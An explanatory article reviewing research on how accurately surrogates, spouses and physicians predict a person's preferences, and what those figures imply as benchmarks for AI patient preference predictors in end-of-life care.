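# Human proxies as the benchmark for AI systems that infer a person's preferences

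## What is being compared when an AI system is measured against a human proxy?

A human proxy is a person who predicts or decides what someone else would want. In medicine this person is called a surrogate, and is usually a relative. Hospitals need many surrogates because roughly a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when a key decision falls due, as Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. For about twenty years, bioethicists have proposed algorithms that would take over part of the surrogate's work. The usual test of such an algorithm compares its accuracy with that of surrogates, where accuracy is the share of cases in which a prediction matches the person's own stated choice. The same comparison seems a natural test for any AI system that works out what a person wants and then acts on it.

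A 71-year-old man has a major stroke that leaves him in a coma and on a ventilator. Some weeks later, his doctors think he is unlikely to wake. He left no advance directive, a document that records how a person wants to be treated if they can no longer decide. The team has to know whether to try to restart his heart if it stops, so a doctor asks his daughter. She thinks he would have said no, but the hospital's AI system predicts that he would have said yes.

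The case is invented, but it closely resembles one that researchers put to people who were well enough to answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reproduces the question from that earlier study, which describes a nearly identical stroke with the same coma and breathing machine.

### What the daughter has to answer

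A doctor who asks a daughter to decide for her father is asking what he would choose, not what she wants for him or even what she thinks would be best for him. According to Shalowitz and colleagues, the law in most of the United States has clinicians turn to a surrogate, who is either named by the patient or determined by a fixed ranking of relatives. The surrogate is instructed to make the decision the patient would have made if able, a standard called substituted judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces this standard to respect for autonomy, since it lets a patient who cannot decide still get his own decision, or the closest thing to it that other people can reconstruct.

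*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper mainly about children, separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the circumstances from the moral claim that this is the right decision. Accuracy bears only on the factual question, so even if a system always predicted the patient's decision correctly, the moral claim would still need its own defence.

The other standard is best interests, under which the surrogate chooses whatever does most for the patient's well-being. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, describe it as the fallback when nobody can tell what the patient would have wanted. Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order in which the surrogate follows the wishes the patient expressed, then wishes that others presume from his values and past choices, and turns to best interests only if neither is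 known. The law in England and Wales starts with best interests instead. According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, every decision for a person who lacks capacity must serve that person's best interests. The Act deliberately leaves the term undefined, so whoever decides must weigh all the relevant circumstances, including the person's past wishes.

The two standards often give the same answer. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, observe that preferences carry weight under both, since getting what one wants is usually good evidence of being well off and may be part of it. But when the standards differ, the scoring goes wrong. Suppose a daughter knows that her father would have accepted every treatment because he feared dying, but she refuses resuscitation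 because she thinks it would only hurt him. She may have decided well by the best-interests standard, but her answer would be scored as a wrong prediction. Some surrogates do decide this way. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five would not use a predictor at all, because they had been deciding by the patient's interests and did not need a forecast of the patient's choice.

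### Where a prediction comes from

Value inference means estimating what a person prefers or values from evidence such as their words, choices, records or characteristics. A daughter acting as her parent's proxy draws on a lifetime of shared meals and arguments. Software has made simpler inferences for years, and *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a 2024 review, lists the data it uses as purchases, clicks and how long people look at something.

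Several kinds of evidence could indicate what the father would want, some much more directly than others. Population data show what people of his age, schooling and religion say they would want. His medical records show which treatments he accepted and which he refused. His emails and social media posts are his own words, but he probably wrote few of them with a ventilator in mind. Questionnaires and interviews are much more direct, but someone must have conducted them while he could still talk. In choice experiments, a person makes a series of trade-offs, such as more months of life against a clearer head, which reveal values he might not be able to state if asked.

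Two proposals for medicine divide mainly over which of this evidence to use.

The patient preference predictor, or PPP, is an algorithm that predicts a patient's treatment choice from the choices of similar people. Rid and Wendler propose surveying a representative sample of adults about ten to twenty scenarios in which they could no longer decide for themselves, recording their characteristics, and fitting a statistical model to the answers. Their example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education, unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1 per cent chance of ever reasoning, remembering and communicating again. The model would estimate her choice from her age, her education and any other characteristics found to predict people's choices.

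The personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, is built on material from or about the individual patient, usually with a large language model. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning an existing model, that is, training it further on the patient's own writing, records and questionnaire answers. Staff or relatives could then question the model as though it were a digital double of the patient.

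Their opening example shows how the two predictors could disagree. S, a woman of 26, has been in a persistent vegetative state for months, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might find that most young women of her background would refuse it, while a P4 might find in S's own writing that she would want it. This difference is the reason for having a P4. Critics had complained that a forecast from other people's answers does not respect the individual. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) repeats that complaint against the PPP but also argues against the P4. Neither predictor had been built when its inventors described it. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, they had not finished and formally tested a detailed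 prototype of their own, although another group had published an early system along similar lines.

The evidence that Earp and colleagues would let a P4 learn from, as listed in 2024, includes what relatives say the patient would want. This complicates any comparison between the daughter and the system. If the system uses her answer as an input, its prediction is not independent of hers, and part of its score is due to her.

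### What the score counts

Nobody can check either answer about the father, because he cannot say what he wants. Even if he recovers, what he says then may differ from what he would have said before the stroke, as Earp and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. Researchers therefore work with people who can still speak for themselves. A patient answers questions about hypothetical scenarios, a surrogate predicts those answers without seeing them, and the researchers count the matches. Surrogates are right about 68 per cent of the time on this test, according to the research that Shalowitz and colleagues summarise. Rid and Wendler propose testing a PPP in the same way, comparing both its predictions and the surrogate's with the patient's answers.

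The human score is a rate of agreement between two sets of answers to imaginary situations. Those answers are choices, which may not be quite the right target. Schwan, a critic of the P4, asked whether such a system should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits the patient's values, and Earp and colleagues sided with values. They give the example of a patient who would refuse an intravenous drug purely from a morbid fear of needles, and they do not think anyone should withhold the drug for that reason. A test that counts matches with stated choices would count a prediction of refusal as correct.

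### A comparison, a minimum or a ceiling

Suppose relatives match 68 out of 100 answers in such a test and the hospital's system matches 72. People draw at least three conclusions from such scores, and these conclusions are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is that, on these questions and for these patients, the system was right somewhat more often than the relatives. This factual claim holds only if both faced the same patients and scenarios. Earp and colleagues think such a comparison is the best anyone can do when there is no way to learn what the incapacitated patient would want, which seems right. But a better average doesn't show that the system is right about the father and his daughter is wrong. The relatives' 68 percent is an average that includes people who hardly knew what the patient wanted, and this daughter may have talked with her father about exactly this situation.

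A hospital that goes on to conclude that the system is good enough to use is treating the human score as a minimum. That conclusion depends on a further premise about how much accuracy is enough, which the test did not establish. Under the 2024 proposal, a P4 "would only have to be somewhat more accurate" than surrogates to be useful. The parity standard is slightly lower and counts an AI system as accurate enough once it equals the human proxy it would replace or advise. Bioethicists dispute both standards. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, whose objection Earp and colleagues quote, hold that a system should demonstrably exceed surrogates if it will be used to question their judgment or settle disputes among them. For a patient with no family, a score of 72 might be a real gain, because the alternative is no personal information. For this patient, whose daughter is in the room and disagrees,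 four extra matches in a hundred seem like weak grounds for overruling her. A relative's score of 68 was never meant as a pass mark, and it means that about one prediction in three is wrong.

The human score can also indicate the best score anyone could achieve. Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, argues that researchers cannot validate a PPP beyond the limit set by people's own inconsistency, since preferences about future medical decisions are only 60 to 80 per cent reliable. If the father would have changed a fair number of his answers between spring and autumn, some of the errors counted against his daughter are due to his own inconsistency.

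That is a reason to expect a ceiling somewhere, but it doesn't show that surrogates have already reached it. The daughter may have used everything there is to know about her father, or she may have been reading her own wishes into him, a bias that Rid and Wendler worry about. If she has, a system without that bias would have room to improve on her. Earp and colleagues concede that surrogates may already be at the upper limit and say that the only way to find out is to build a full prototype and compare the two.

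Someone who requires a system to clearly beat surrogates, but also believes that surrogates are already about as accurate as anyone can be, has ruled the system out before seeing any data. That position may be defensible, but it isn't an objection to the system's accuracy.

### Predicting, advising and deciding

So far the hospital's system has only made a prediction about the father, which may be true or false. It would be advising if it gave that prediction to the person who chooses whether the team restarts his heart, and deciding if it made that choice itself.

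The people who proposed these tools saw the difference early. Shalowitz and colleagues considered using a statistical prediction to supplement the surrogate or replace them, or letting people pick one or the other in their advance directives. Rid and Wendler later set out a finer scale of how much weight the prediction carries, which Funer and Hempeler summarise. At the lowest level, a patient preference predictor (PPP) is an aid to discussion. As a "weak default", its prediction stands unless the surrogate objects. As a "strong default", it stands unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values.

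The effect of the 28 wrong predictions in every hundred depends on how much authority the system has. If it is an aid to discussion, the daughter can compare its prediction with what she remembers and catch some of the errors. She may also abandon a correct answer because the system disagreed, so a test of the system as an aid should compare how often she is right with its help and without it. Scoring the daughter and the system separately does not measure this. If the system's prediction is a weak default, an error stands whenever the surrogate is too tired or too deep in grief to object. If the system decides, doctors give or withhold treatment on the basis of all 28 errors. A hospital could reasonably accept this level of accuracy in a system that informs the discussion but not in one that makes the decision.

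These roles may be harder to keep separate in a hospital ward than on paper. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the possibility that surrogates and clinicians might feel a moral or even a legal duty to follow a highly accurate P4, and so lose the freedom to consider the patient's best interests. A less accurate P4 could have a similar effect if it sounded confident. Earp and colleagues warn that language models write confidently regardless of how likely they are to be right, and suggest that a P4 should report its own uncertainty. In 2026 they added that hospitals would need policies that keep humans responsible for the decision. Nobody has tested, with a working P4, whether such a policy would hold when an unsure surrogate is shown the system's prediction.

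Outside medicine, there is often no family member to review an AI system's prediction before a decision is made. An AI assistant that declines an invitation or moves money on its owner's behalf may predict and decide in a single step, with nobody to notice a mistake. People who know someone well guess that person's choices correctly about two times in three. It is unclear whether this figure helps determine how often an AI system must be right before anyone should let it act on its own guess.

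## How well do people predict what someone close to them wants?

Surrogates' predictions of patients' treatment choices matched the patients' own answers 68 per cent of the time in a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. The review covered 16 studies, which put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 paired responses.

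### How the studies worked

Each scenario described a state in which the patient could no longer make decisions and named a treatment. The patient said whether he or she would want the treatment, and in all 16 studies the surrogate predicted that answer without seeing it. Patients had picked some of the surrogates, and the others were the relatives with first priority under state law. Each patient-surrogate pair gave seven or eight paired responses on average.

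More than nine in ten of the scenarios involved life-sustaining treatment, usually a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). The 68 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how well a daughter would predict where her father wants to live or how much pain he would tolerate to stay alert.

The 68 per cent average also combines easy and hard questions. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues used a subset of scenarios from the same studies for another comparison, and in that subset surrogates were right 78 per cent of the time, ten points more often. They suggested that many of these scenarios were easier because they concerned the patient's current health or situations that most people have heard of, such as coma and CPR. An AI system that beat the surrogate average by a few points on its own set of questions might therefore have done so only because its questions were easier.

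Accuracy varies far more than that within individual studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) tabulates the results of many of them. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs led by Sulmasy, accuracy ranged from 37 to 73 per cent across scenarios, with an average of 66. In a smaller 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft, it ranged from 17 to 97 per cent, with an average of 63. Both averages are close to the 68 per cent in the review, but each study included at least one scenario in which surrogates were wrong most of the time.

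### Later evidence

Clayton and colleagues gathered 34 papers, published from 1992 to 2022, on how well families understand the wishes of a relative with dementia. In the 26 that examined how accurately surrogates predict those wishes, the median accuracy was 71 per cent. The middle half of the reported figures fell between 64 and 75 per cent, and the full range was 33 to 100 per cent.

The reviewers ranked every percentage, using the average where a study gave a range, and took the median and quartiles. This gives a trial with a dozen families the same weight as a survey of thousands, so the extremes are of almost no use. Both extremes come from one trial with 14 pairs. All eight surrogates who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, choosing among only three kinds of care, while a third of those who had heard a verbal description did. The range from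 64 to 75% is more useful, and it agrees well with the earlier review. Some of that agreement may come from shared data, since four of the studies in the table date from 2000 or earlier and could be in both reviews.

Some large or recent studies fall well outside that range. In Moorman's 2009 analysis of 2,750 couples, 87 per cent of spouses predicted correctly for a scenario of cognitive impairment and 74 per cent for one involving pain. In Dening's 2016 study of 60 pairs, the average was only 39 per cent: 51 for treatment in the patient's current health, 36 after a severe stroke with coma and 30 for cancer. Some of this variation must be due to the questionnaires, because a surrogate who chooses among five possible answers will match less often than one who chooses between two. Clayton and colleagues also looked for any publication that judged whether 71 per cent is high or low, and found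 none.

A Swiss survey shows how much measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners had filled in the same questionnaire. Each person used a four-step scale to rate how important 11 things would be to their partner in the last six months of life, such as being free of pain or not dying alone. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of the 11 (46 per cent), which is below the well-known figure of 68 per cent. Counting only whether they chose the correct side of the scale, important or unimportant, they got 8.6 right (78 per cent), which is above it.

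The survey also asked about three medical decisions, and people predicted their partner's choice correctly on 1.9 of them on average. They did best on whether the partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment after losing capacity with little hope of regaining it. On that question 81 per cent were correct, though almost 95 per cent of respondents would forgo it themselves. On CPR, 27 per cent were wrong about their partner's preference. They did worst on where their partner would choose to die, with 42 per cent putting their partner on the wrong side of the scale. Meier and colleagues warn that some couples may have filled in the paper questionnaire together, so true accuracy could be lower.

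Many of the key studies are more than a decade old because large new studies of this kind are rare, according to Meier and colleagues. They add that researchers still cite the older studies widely for their rigorous methods and thorough assessments of accuracy. A newer review, McGowan, Zoucha and Kalarchian's *Surrogate Medical Decision-Making in Dementia*, draws on searches from August 2025 and covers 18 studies, but it examines what surrogates take into account and how they feel about it, so it does not update the accuracy figures.

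### What was supposed to help

Letting patients choose their own surrogate does not seem to make predictions more accurate. In the 2006 review, surrogates the patient had named were no more accurate than those assigned by law. Similarly, in Moorman's 2009 study, spouses who held power of attorney for health care did no better than spouses who did not. One plausible reason is that most people would name the spouse or child the law would have picked anyway.

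Accuracy seems to depend somewhat on who the relative is. Among the studies that Clayton and colleagues tabulate, Parks (2011) found that spouses predicted the patient's answers more accurately than adult children did, and that surrogates from families with little conflict did better than those from families with more. Zettel-Watson (2008) found that wives were right 74 per cent of the time and husbands 69 per cent. In the Swiss survey, however, sex, age and education made no consistent difference.

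The other standard advice is to talk about one's wishes beforehand, but evidence conflicts on whether this improves accuracy. The 2006 review found that it did not. *More Talk, Less Paper* (Sulmasy and colleagues, 1994) studied 50 pairs of outpatients and surrogates, with the surrogates selected by the legal ranking, and linked prior discussion to accuracy that was 29 per cent higher on average. Sulmasy's study of 300 pairs found the association again four years later. The odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval 1.56 to 2.28) when the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. For a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time, that means about 74 per cent.

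There are several ways both results could be right. First, neither of Sulmasy's studies assigned anyone to talk, so families who discuss dying may predict better because of some other difference between them and families who don't. The 1994 data give good reason to suspect this, because not going to church was associated with an even larger increase in accuracy, 34 per cent. A surrogate is unlikely to learn more about a patient by staying away from church, so churchgoing presumably stands in for something else about the people involved, and having had a conversation may do so too.

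How researchers score "don't know" answers may explain more of it. In Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 couples, spouses gave a wrong answer in 12 to 22 per cent of cases and were uncertain in another 11 to 16 per cent. Spouses were less often uncertain when the patient had discussed their wishes, but no less often wrong. Discussion will therefore appear to raise accuracy if a researcher scores "don't know" as a miss, but not if the researcher counts only wrong answers. The finding also suggests that a conversation can make an unsure surrogate confident without correcting a mistaken one.

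Families' reports of their own conversations are also unreliable. Fried's 2017 study separately asked 350 patients and their surrogates which planning steps they had taken, and the two agreed only 75 per cent of the time. A study that compares families who talked with those who didn't will therefore put many of them in the wrong group, which could easily hide a real but modest benefit of talking.

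Experiments avoid most of these problems, and the ones that Clayton and colleagues list are fairly encouraging, though small. In the Matheis-Kraft study, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not. Towsley (2022) studied 36 nursing-home residents, whose preferences were recorded on video, along with their relatives and staff. Accuracy was 58 and 66 per cent in the two intervention groups and 43 per cent in the control group. That is a considerable improvement, but it only raised accuracy to the level at which surrogates in other studies usually start. On balance, a detailed conversation about specific situations probably helps, but merely having "talked about it" at some point has little measurable effect.

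*Substituted judgment* (1991) compared chronically ill elderly patients' wishes about resuscitation with predictions made by a close relative and by the patient's own doctor. The patients said whether they would want to be resuscitated in their current health, and whether they would want it if they had progressive dementia. Ninety per cent expected their doctor to represent their wishes accurately, and 87 per cent expected it of their family. Agreement between the predictions and the patients' answers ranged from 59 to 88 per cent.

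The same researchers also calculated kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when prediction is perfect. Neither the relatives nor the doctors scored above 0.3 in either scenario. Only 16 per cent of the patients had ever discussed resuscitation with the relative, and 7 per cent with the doctor.

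Physicians have done no better in later comparisons. Druley, Ditto and Moore (1993) summarised earlier research in which physicians' predictions were usually no better than chance, and Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which physicians were less accurate than surrogates. *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, a newsletter article on the 2006 review, gives physicians' accuracy as 63 per cent. If that figure is about right, surrogates who have known the patient for a lifetime are only about five percentage points more accurate than physicians who may have met the patient a few times a year.

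### Spouses, roommates and the average consumer

Most couples talk about dinner more often than about whether they would want a ventilator, so one might expect people to predict each other's everyday tastes much better than their wishes about dying.

*Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) collects earlier results from consumer and social psychology. Those studies measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when predictions are unrelated to the person's preferences and 1 when they track them perfectly. For attitudes, interests and purchases, the correlation was 0.08 when people predicted the average American consumer and 0.51 when they predicted their own spouse. For activities such as cleaning a room or going to a bar, it was 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for college roommates. When spouses predicted each other's opinion of new product ideas, it was only 0.27.

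These correlations can't be converted into percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared with the 68%. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is about a quarter for a correlation of 0.51. People clearly predict better when they know someone than when they know nothing about them, but spouses are not far better than roommates, at least for this sort of question.

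Scheibehenne and colleagues then tested whether partners predict each other's preferences better the longer they have been together. They recruited 38 young couples, together for an average of two years, and 20 older couples, together for an average of almost 41. Each partner rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale and predicted the other's ratings. The researchers chose unusual items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that nobody could answer by remembering what their partner had said about them. Random guessing would have matched the partner's exact rating 25 per cent of the time.

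The older couples did worse.

| | Younger couples | Older couples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all items | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Correct where the partners' tastes agreed | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Correct where the partners' tastes differed | 33.9% | 26.1% |
| Prediction equal to one's own rating, where tastes differed | 37.2% | 48.0% |
| Share the predictors believed they had got right | 61.6% | 62.0% |

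Where husband and wife liked different things, the older couples, after four decades together, predicted each other's preferences only about one point better than random guessing. They would have been more accurate if they had named the most popular answer in their age group. Older people's tastes were a little less stable when they were asked again six to eight weeks later, but that does not explain why they predicted less accurately than younger couples, because the gap grew to almost nine points on the items where tastes had stayed the same.

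Twenty couples is a small sample, and a much larger study found instead that longer relationships went with slightly better predictions. *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018) used a nationally representative German panel in which 2,854 partners rated common foods, from sliced apples to tofu sausage, on a seven-point scale. Predictions were off by about one point on average. Age made no further difference once the researchers took relationship length into account.

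Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter offer several reasons for the disagreement. The earlier couples were a convenience sample, and the dishes were exotic. Couples in their first years may also be unusually attentive, which would make the young group the exception. These explanations are reasonable, and the panel deserves more trust on whether long marriages make people worse at predicting. But in the panel, thirty more years together reduced the prediction error by only 0.15 of a point on a seven-point scale. The same researchers cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies that found no link between the length of a relationship and accuracy. Either way, couples seem to learn surprisingly little about each other's tastes after the early years.

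### Why people who know each other get it wrong

In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues wrote that nobody knew why surrogates are so often inaccurate. Psychologists have since learned somewhat more, largely from experiments with couples and shoppers.

The best-supported cause of wrong predictions is projection, which means taking one's own wishes for the other person's. *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) is one of several studies that found that surrogates' own preferences account for more of the variation in their predictions than the patients' preferences do. The table of couples shows projection in predictions about omelettes and kitchens too. When partners' tastes differed, almost half of older people's predictions for their partner matched their own rating and were therefore wrong.

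Projection is still a reasonable strategy, because it gives the right answer whenever two people agree, and partners agree somewhat more often than strangers. In the 2010 experiment, partners gave identical ratings to 34.5 per cent of the items, compared with 30.5 per cent for strangers of the opposite sex and similar age. For someone who knows nothing about a particular film, "she'll probably feel as I do" is a sensible first guess. But people apparently can't tell when to stop projecting. Partners in the German panel became slightly more alike over the years and projected slightly more, which may partly explain why their predictions improved.

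In medicine, surrogates may project their own idea of what an illness would be like onto the patient. Bravo's 2017 study, which Clayton and colleagues also include, asked 235 patient-surrogate pairs to imagine three states of ill health. When the two rated the quality of life in a state differently, the surrogate was more likely to be wrong about what treatment the patient would want. A son who thinks life after a stroke would be unbearable will tend to predict that his mother would refuse treatment, even if she thinks she could manage. Personal experience could make this worse. In Sulmasy's 1998 study, surrogates who had been through life-sustaining treatment with someone before had 0.41 times the odds of predicting correctly compared with those who had not. The study does not establish why, but people who have watched one relative on a ventilator may find it hard to imagine that another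 would feel differently about it.

A second cause is that people rely on old impressions of the person and neglect newer evidence. In *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, Lerouge and Warlop (2006) had consumers predict other people's attitudes to products and gave them feedback about those people's actual attitudes. Familiarity with the person could reduce accuracy, even though the feedback should have helped most when predictors could add it to existing knowledge. Predictors took in the feedback and even adjusted how much they projected their own attitudes onto the other person. But when predicting, they fell back on impressions they had stored earlier, which were less informative than the feedback.

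This is a failure to use evidence that the person already has. An AI system could avoid it by giving proper weight to what its user said last week, but could make the same mistake if it kept an outdated profile of that user.

*An information theory account of preference prediction accuracy* (Pollmann and Scheibehenne, 2015) concludes that couples combine general knowledge of what most people like with specific knowledge of their partner's rarer preferences. In a 2010 study of couples, older people's predictions for their partner overlapped more with what they thought an average person of that age would like. Younger people relied more on what was particular to their partner and predicted more accurately as a result.

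Overconfidence keeps people from correcting their other errors because, as Meier and colleagues point out, those who believe they already know see little need to ask. The couples in that experiment believed they had predicted about 62 per cent of the items correctly, but they had predicted only 40 per cent. Older women were more confident than older men, at 69 per cent against 56, but no more accurate. In the Swiss survey, over 80 per cent of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt they knew their partner's general wishes very well did predict more accurately than those who felt they knew them badly, but the difference was small. They got about two-thirds of a wish more exactly right, out of 11.

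Affection may also contribute. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd note that partners have reasons to see each other as more similar than they are, and that they tell each other white lies to keep the peace. A husband who praises a dish he dislikes, for example, can mislead his wife about his tastes. The 2010 experiment did not test this directly.

### Too much treatment or too little

A surrogate can make two kinds of error: accepting a treatment the patient would have refused, or refusing one the patient wanted. Accuracy scores count both errors equally. Researchers who have looked at which error surrogates make more often report too much treatment. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates tended to choose more aggressive care than patients wanted, and research from intensive care units in which surrogates leaned towards burdensome treatment in the hope of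 extending the patient's life. These findings are partly about what surrogates choose, which can differ from what they think the patient wants. A daughter who can't bring herself to stop her father's treatment may know that he would have stopped it.

This tendency varies between groups. Schmid's 2010 study of 64 pairs found that, where families had done little planning, Black surrogates erred towards too little treatment and White surrogates towards too much, while more planning improved accuracy in all groups. Shifting all surrogates' predictions towards less treatment would therefore help some patients and harm others, and the harm would fall unevenly by race.

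The errors are more consistent on the details of daily care. Whitlatch (2009) asked 267 people with cognitive impairment how much 24 things mattered to them, and asked their carers to predict the answers. The carers generally knew which things were important, but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24. In Miller's 2019 study, carers underestimated how much the person with dementia cared about keeping up social activities, not being a burden and who helped them.

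## What does an accuracy of 68 per cent show?

A score of 68 per cent means little on its own. It would be good if a stranger could have scored only 50 on the same questions, but poor if a stranger could have scored 75. The highest achievable score also matters, because patients don't always give the same answer when asked again.

### Predicting the same answer for everyone

In a national US survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Someone who had never met any of these people could have predicted "no" for all of them and been right 75 per cent of the time. Base-rate prediction is predicting the most common answer for everyone, without using anything known about the individual.

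Surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy is an average over many scenarios, and opinion divides much more evenly on some of them than on hopeless coma. Showing that surrogates do worse than a stranger guessing from an opinion poll would require testing both on the same scenarios.

Shalowitz and colleagues made that comparison in 2007. They first built a simple rule from published surveys. According to those surveys, most Americans think that being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate is no better than death, and many want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1 per cent chance of a condition they would find acceptable. The rule therefore predicts that a patient wants the treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise.

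The researchers then went back to the scenarios from the surrogate studies. They kept those that involved a life-saving treatment, described the patient's likely condition afterwards, and had figures for how many patients wanted the treatment and how many surrogates predicted correctly. Rid and Wendler count 47 such scenarios. The rule's score on each was the percentage of patients whose choice it matched, so if 80 per cent refused a treatment and the rule predicted refusal, it scored 80. Overall the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent.

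The rule used no information about any patient, not even age or religion. The surrogates knew the patients well, but on average they were no more accurate than the rule.

The researchers had some discretion, though not much, in applying the rule, and their choices may have raised its score. Many scenarios gave no odds and described recovery only as "unlikely", so the researchers had the rule predict refusal when the wording was gloomy and acceptance when it was hopeful. The rule was fairly weak because it gives everyone in a scenario the same answer. It can never score higher than the majority answer for that scenario, and it scores lower whenever it picks the minority side. A stranger who knew the majority answer each time would have scored at least 78.5 per cent and probably more.

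Rid and Wendler describe another study with the same result. Among 401 patients and the surrogates they had chosen, the preferences of the average person predicted the patients' answers as accurately as the surrogates did.

However, base-rate prediction is wrong about every person whose preference is unusual, and its average score hides this. A hospital that followed the 2007 rule would withhold life support from everyone in a hopeless coma, including those who would have wanted it. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some cultural and religious groups systematically want different end-of-life treatment from the rest of the population. A daughter who knows that her father belongs to such a group and shares its views can correctly predict his preference when the rule would not.

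### Agreement by chance

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected score that appeared with the 1991 study of resuscitation wishes, takes lopsided answers into account in a different way.

Suppose that 75 out of 100 patients say "no" to a treatment, and that their surrogates also predict "no" 75 times. If the predictions were unrelated to the answers, both would still be "no" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25 per cent of pairs and "yes" in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 per cent, so chance agreement is 62.5 per cent. If the surrogates actually match 68 per cent of the answers, kappa (observed minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement) is (0.68 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the answers and the predictions were both split evenly, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and the same 68 per cent would give a kappa of 0.36.

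When nearly everyone gives the same answer, any two people's answers will mostly match. This probably explains why agreement in the 1991 study reached 88 per cent in places but kappa never rose above 0.3.

Claims about "chance" also need care, because the figure for chance depends on the method of guessing. Rid and Wendler write that surrogates predict "only somewhat better than chance", and *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* describes the decisions of estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed surrogates as "often no better than chance". In the example above, tossing a coin would match 50 per cent of the answers, guessing "no" at random three times in four would match 62.5 per cent, and always guessing "no" would match 75 per cent. Surrogates, at 68 per cent, are more accurate than the first two methods and less accurate than the third.

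How can they know something about the patients and still lose? The full set of results for the 100 pairs makes it clearer.

| | Patient says no | Patient says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts no | 59 | 16 |
| Surrogate predicts yes | 16 | 9 |

The surrogates identify nine of the 25 patients who want treatment. Random guessing in the same proportions would identify about six, and base-rate prediction would identify none. But the surrogates also wrongly predict "yes" for 16 patients who would refuse. They have some knowledge of which patients are unusual, but they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

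A doctor could still learn something from such a surrogate. Before anyone speaks to the family, the chance that the patient wants treatment is 25 per cent. It rises to nine in 25, or 36 per cent, if the surrogate predicts "yes", and falls to 16 in 75, or 21 per cent, if the surrogate predicts "no". But even after a "yes", the better guess in this example is that the patient does not want treatment.

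Couples' predictions about food follow a similar pattern. Pollmann and Scheibehenne asked 199 newlywed couples which of 12 restaurant dishes they would order and which their partner would order. People would order 66 per cent of the dishes, so anyone who mostly predicted "yes" would get many of the likes right without knowing anything about their partner. People correctly predicted 78 per cent of the dishes their partner would order and 62 per cent of those their partner would not, but this gap does not necessarily mean that they knew likes better than dislikes.

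Pollmann and Scheibehenne corrected for this by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number expected from random guessing in the same proportions. A result of 1 means no specific knowledge of the partner. The average was 1.34 for likes and 1.87 for dislikes, which reverses the first impression. Spouses had more specific knowledge of their partner's dislikes, which were less common than likes. For the 100 surrogates in the table, the same calculation gives 1.44 for the patients who want treatment and 1.05 for those who don't.

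Overall, the newlyweds were right about roughly 73 per cent of the dishes, while a stranger who assumed that everybody would order everything would have been right about 66 per cent. The gap would be smaller if the stranger knew which dishes were unpopular. Even so, couples predicting dinner orders probably beat the base rate by somewhat more than surrogates predicting life-support choices did, perhaps because the couples had watched each other order dinner.

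### How often people agree with themselves

Test-retest agreement is how often people give the same answer when someone asks them the same question again later.

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that had asked patients about end-of-life care more than once. The review included 59 of the 296 articles assessed, and 24 of those had enough data to show what share of people or preferences stayed the same. In 17 of the 24, more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable. The reviewers did not calculate an overall average because the studies differed so much in how patients were asked, how long passed before they were asked again and what counted as a change.

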